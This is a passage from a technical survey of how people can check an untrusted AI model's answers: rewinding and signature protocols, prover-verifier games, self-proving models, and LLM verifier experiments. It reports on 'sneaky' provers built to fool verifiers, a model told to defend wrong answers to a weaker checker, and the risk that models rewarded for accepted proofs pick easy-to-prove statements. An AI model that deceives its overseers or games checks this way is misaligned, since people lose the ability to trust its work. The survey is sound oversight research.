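Three papers soon built on these results, each sharing at least one author with the July paper or the paper that proved the impossibility theorem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a user who runs an AI model can save and restore its state. The model computes its record, and the user restores the same saved state before each question about it, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The model therefore resembles Blum and Kannan's memoryless programs and the resettable servers of Goldreich, Juba and Sudan.

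This replaces both the hash tree and the checksums, and the protocol is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power. After the user has studied the circuit once, the time they need no longer grows with its size, apart from logarithmic factors. But the guarantee is lost if the model can store information anywhere the user doesn't restore, such as in a file or on a website.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the program takes a majority vote over many guesses. With about 67 million guesses, the user consulted the classifier a median of 80 times and took an eighth as long as a direct count, while the server took about 60 times as long as a direct count. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion. However, the votes were unusually robust,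 since about 30% of the guesses could change without affecting the result. If only 1% could change, the user would have to consult the classifier about 2,800 times for the same certainty.

In November, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, removed the back-and-forth between user and server. Their server keeps a short proof that it updates after every step, which suits an AI model that works with a user over a long period. For robust computations, the user checks the proof with a secret key that determines which oracle answers to test. The number of tests grows with λ/ε, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128 and ε = 1%, the user needs 12,800 tests before constant factors, so the method saves no work on a task with 10,000 judgements and helps only on much longer tasks.

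The key has to stay secret because a server that knew which answers the user would test could lie about the others. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that, without such a key, a user who uses no randomness can't check all robust computations with few oracle queries and a short public setup. Even a simple majority vote can't be checked under these conditions.

They avoid the problem by having the oracle sign each answer together with its question. The server then proves that its record contains only valid signatures. This works even for the odd-or-even program, because the server can't forge even one answer. Anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle. But while the server might predict the lawyer's opinions, it can't predict signatures, so the lawyer would have to answer and sign all 10,000 questions. Signatures are therefore better suited to databases and laboratory instruments than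 to human judgement.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, arrived at signed answers independently while studying privacy. In one of their examples, an employer wants to check an AI model's verdict that an employee is fit for work, but the employee doesn't want to reveal the medical records behind it. If checking requires a doctor's opinion of those records, the employer can't ask for that opinion without seeing them. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations with a random oracle have no protocol that keeps such data hidden, even if the user may do as much work as the full computation requires. Adding a second debater doesn't help, because a dishonest debater who knows the secret can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the impossibility proof still applies. With signed answers, the employer can check the verdict without seeing the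 records, but has to trust the doctor to sign only genuine opinions and to keep the signing key safe.

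## Language models as provers and verifiers: what has been measured

In the protocols for lawyers and databases, a designer writes the verifier and proves that it is sound. Other researchers have used neural networks as the verifier, the prover, or both. This extends checking to tasks for which nobody has a proof system, but a learned verifier usually comes with test results for only the provers that took part, instead of a proof that it is sound against every possible prover.

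### Training a verifier against a prover that always argues for yes

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with a game between two small networks. The verifier earns a reward for a correct yes-or-no answer, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The researchers hoped the verifier would learn to require evidence that exists only for true claims.

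Whether this can work depends on who moves first and when the verifier sees the question. If the verifier fixes its strategy before it sees the question and before the prover moves, every equilibrium of the game is a complete and sound protocol. If the prover moves first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before it picks a strategy, it can choose the right answer to that question without learning to check anything.

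Anil and colleagues tested the idea on 10×10 images of red and blue squares. Each image contains a plus sign, and the verifier has to determine its colour. The verifier can see only part of the image, and the prover's message tells it where to look. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign when its claim was true, and the coordinates of the most convincing patch when its claim was false. The verifier looked there and rejected the false claims.

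High accuracy in training could also mean that the verifier has learned to recognize a habit of this particular prover. To test this, the researchers froze the verifier, then either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would fool it. On a measure they call both precision and specificity, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 in both tests. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that false proofs the frozen verifier would accept may still exist but be hard to find.

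### From a single message to a conversation

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the link between equilibrium and soundness in that game depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds, and both players' scores depend on the worst case instead of the average. They prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are in an approximate equilibrium with the verifier moving first.

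The theorem doesn't show that any trained pair has reached such an equilibrium. Training uses a finite set of examples and normally reduces the average error, so the verifier may still always fail on a few inputs.

In their larger experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems with correct human-written solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into some of the solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a program met its description, with help from the stronger GPT-4o as prover. After eight rounds of training, the two best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

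Part of this advantage probably came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs, because its training data included only the cases it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, it became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. They also warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that this kind of training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one.

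### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a similar game to make a language model's solutions easier to follow. They first found that training a model only to get grade-school maths problems right could make its solutions less legible. They then trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool them.

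As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but, unlike the verifier, worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore helps a user who knows that the prover is trying to be helpful, but a user with an untrusted server can't assume this.

Training for checkability also made the model less accurate. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model trained this way solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. The 2026 paper separates correctness from checkability by training a "translator" whose output must be both faithful and checkable, and reports no loss of accuracy.

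### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

If a sound verifier already exists, only the prover has to learn. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model β-self-proving if, with probability at least β, it convinces a fixed verifier that its answer to an input drawn from some distribution is correct. The verifier must be sound for every input and every prover, but completeness is weaker than usual because the trained model only has to succeed on average. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability at most s, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s.

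Researchers trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. As its proof, the model gives two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and checks that 53 divides both inputs. The division check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The calculation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. A wrong answer of 1 would pass the division check, but no two whole numbers could prove it, because every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

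Amit and colleagues compared several kinds of training on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on answers alone was right most often, but a user couldn't tell which two or so answers in a thousand were wrong. With the model in the last row, the user would accept about 960 of a thousand answers and could be certain of all of them. Of the other 40 or so, about 26 would be correct but lack a valid proof and 14 would be wrong, and the user would have to ask again or look for help elsewhere. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's method for finding common divisors. The model also proved answers for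 some pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy out the method.

This is a demonstration on a toy problem, since the user could easily find the divisor without help. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. But reinforcing a model when a verifier accepts its output has since become a common way to train language models, and Amit and colleagues regard the current technique as an implementation of theirs. However, a verifier used only during training gives no guarantee about later answers. To get one, the user has to run the verifier on each new answer.

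For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier by hand. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) examines when a verifier learned from examples can be guaranteed, on most problems from a given source, to reject every false chain of reasoning. This guarantee is stronger than good average accuracy because it covers every argument a prover might give for those problems. But it requires extra assumptions, such as each problem having only a few correct chains of reasoning, and it doesn't cover a server that can choose the problem.

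A learned verifier's mistakes can also change what the prover writes next. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives guarantees for a verifier that learns while interacting with such provers. It also proves that learning only from conversations with a perfect verifier can take significantly more examples, because those conversations never show what happens after a mistake.

### Off-the-shelf models that question each other

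Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried the format of an interactive proof without any training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. In each of up to twelve rounds, the verifier, usually a weaker model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the least convincing claim. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues say this gives no formal soundness, so they measured how often the reported answers were right.

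The experiments used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Anthropic makes the Sonnet, Haiku and Opus models, and Google makes the Gemini models.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Share reported | Right among reported answers | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
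| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The verifier was most useful when it could find faults without knowing the subject. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the chemistry answers, and all the answers it accepted were correct. Sedoc and colleagues think this is because chemistry questions often need several calculation steps, and a verifier can spot a step that doesn't follow even if it couldn't have found the answer itself.

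On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's approval did not help identify correct answers. The answers it accepted were right 7.1 percentage points less often than those it rejected, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They also describe such a failure as a warning that users could notice without knowing the right answers, which seems mistaken because calculating the difference requires the answer key.

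A much simpler method was more accurate, though it needed more calls to a model. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and reported an answer only if all eight agreed. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the reported answers were right. The conversation with Haiku needed only about three calls. Stricter instructions raised that to about six, but even then it covered 65% of the questions with 89.9% accuracy. The two methods caught different errors. With the stricter instructions, Haiku rejected eight of the twelve wrong answers on which all eight attempts had agreed, and answers that passed both tests were right 96.3% of the time.

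### How many false claims get through

The share of reported answers that are right depends partly on how good the prover is. If a prover is right 97% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything also achieves 97%. Soundness depends instead on the share of false claims that the verifier accepts.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculated how often one model accepted another's false answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 false first answers (32%), but only 25% of the true ones. In the most successful pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's true answers and 110 of its 298 false ones (37%). Repeating an interactive proof could reduce such an error rate, but only if the error rate is limited for every claim. If the verifier lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with an answer, asking it again may not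 help.

They also tested deliberate deception. Sonnet received the right answer to each GPQA question and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which wasn't told this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

These rates, 6% and 9%, are lower than the 15% in the ordinary GPQA runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, where Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 false first answers. The numbers are small, but a difference is plausible because Sonnet's honest mistakes occur on questions that are hard for Sonnet, and probably for Haiku too, while the deception test also included all the easy ones. The test used only two sets of instructions for deceiving the verifier, and a model trained to fool Haiku might do much better.

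### A checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also proved what a fallible person can guarantee. An earlier paper by Zhang and Sedoc had assumed that the person makes no errors and that the rounds are independent. The new theorems drop both assumptions but need limits on three probabilities in each round:

- A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q.
- The person performs the check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model has said.
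- If the claim is true, an honest model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a.

A false claim then passes a round with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q), even if all the person's mistakes favour the model. The person starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. The person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%.

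This works even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds. If the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise sets it to zero, so on average the score never rises, whatever happened before. Because the score starts at 1, a false claim reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

One of their numerical examples shows that several easy checks can be safer than one exact but difficult calculation. The person checks a matrix product with Freivalds's test, where q is 1/2. They assume that a is 99% and c is about 99.1%. Five passed trials then limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while a right one passes with probability at least 91%. They assume that a person who spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly gets everything right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% chance of error, above the 5% target.

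Each additional check also adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. To limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to one in a million, the person needs 21 trials. If they stay equally reliable throughout, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to about 68%. A computer that performs the trials without error needs 20 and always accepts a correct product.

Other tasks have no such efficient test. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has a 1/100 chance of finding it. With c at 90%, the person needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% target. A contract with one bad clause poses the same difficulty, which Chen and colleagues avoid by requiring robust computations. The person may also ask questions prompted by the conversation,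 but only the random checks are certain to count as evidence.

The theorems take the three limits as given. The structure of the task may supply a limit for q, as in Freivalds's test. A limit for c is harder to justify because it has to hold even if the model words its answers to be easy to misread, so an average success rate from an experiment with volunteers wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their protocol with people, and the language models in their simulations didn't follow its rules for checking and accepting, so the simulations don't confirm the theorems.

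### Proof assistants

Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest case where a user can already rely on an untrusted model. A proof assistant such as Lean has a precise language for statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks that each step follows from the rules. The user supplies a statement, the model supplies a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. In the last example's terms, q is zero and c is practically 1, so one passed check is enough.

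A user can have a computer check the proof without understanding it or knowing how the model found it, whether the model understood the problem, or how many attempts failed first. For example, anyone who doubts OpenAI or its model can have a computer recheck the company's November 2026 proof about matrix multiplication.

Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs among their self-proving models because they have the same combination of guarantees. Lean's checker is sound for every statement and every model, as long as its core program has no errors, but the model's ability to find proofs can only be measured. If the model finds no proof, the user learns nothing about whether the statement is true.

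Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and somebody records the balances as natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean defines subtraction on these numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that no balance is ever negative then has a one-line proof, whatever the software does. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts. In the terms of goal-oriented communication, the sensing is safe for a referee that tests the formal statement instead of the bank's actual goal.

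Zhang and colleagues also list this as a limit of their framework. They mention a method that turns an informal proof into formal steps, which a proof assistant checks exactly. The theorem those steps prove may still not match the original claim.

The user can reduce the risk by reading the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This is especially important if the model also wrote the statement, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs benefits from statements that are easy to prove. The bank could also test the statement on a program that it knows overdraws accounts. If the model can prove the property for that program too, the statement is wrong. The statement may still be wrong if the model can't prove it, and Lean can't check for this because it has no formal version of what the bank intended.
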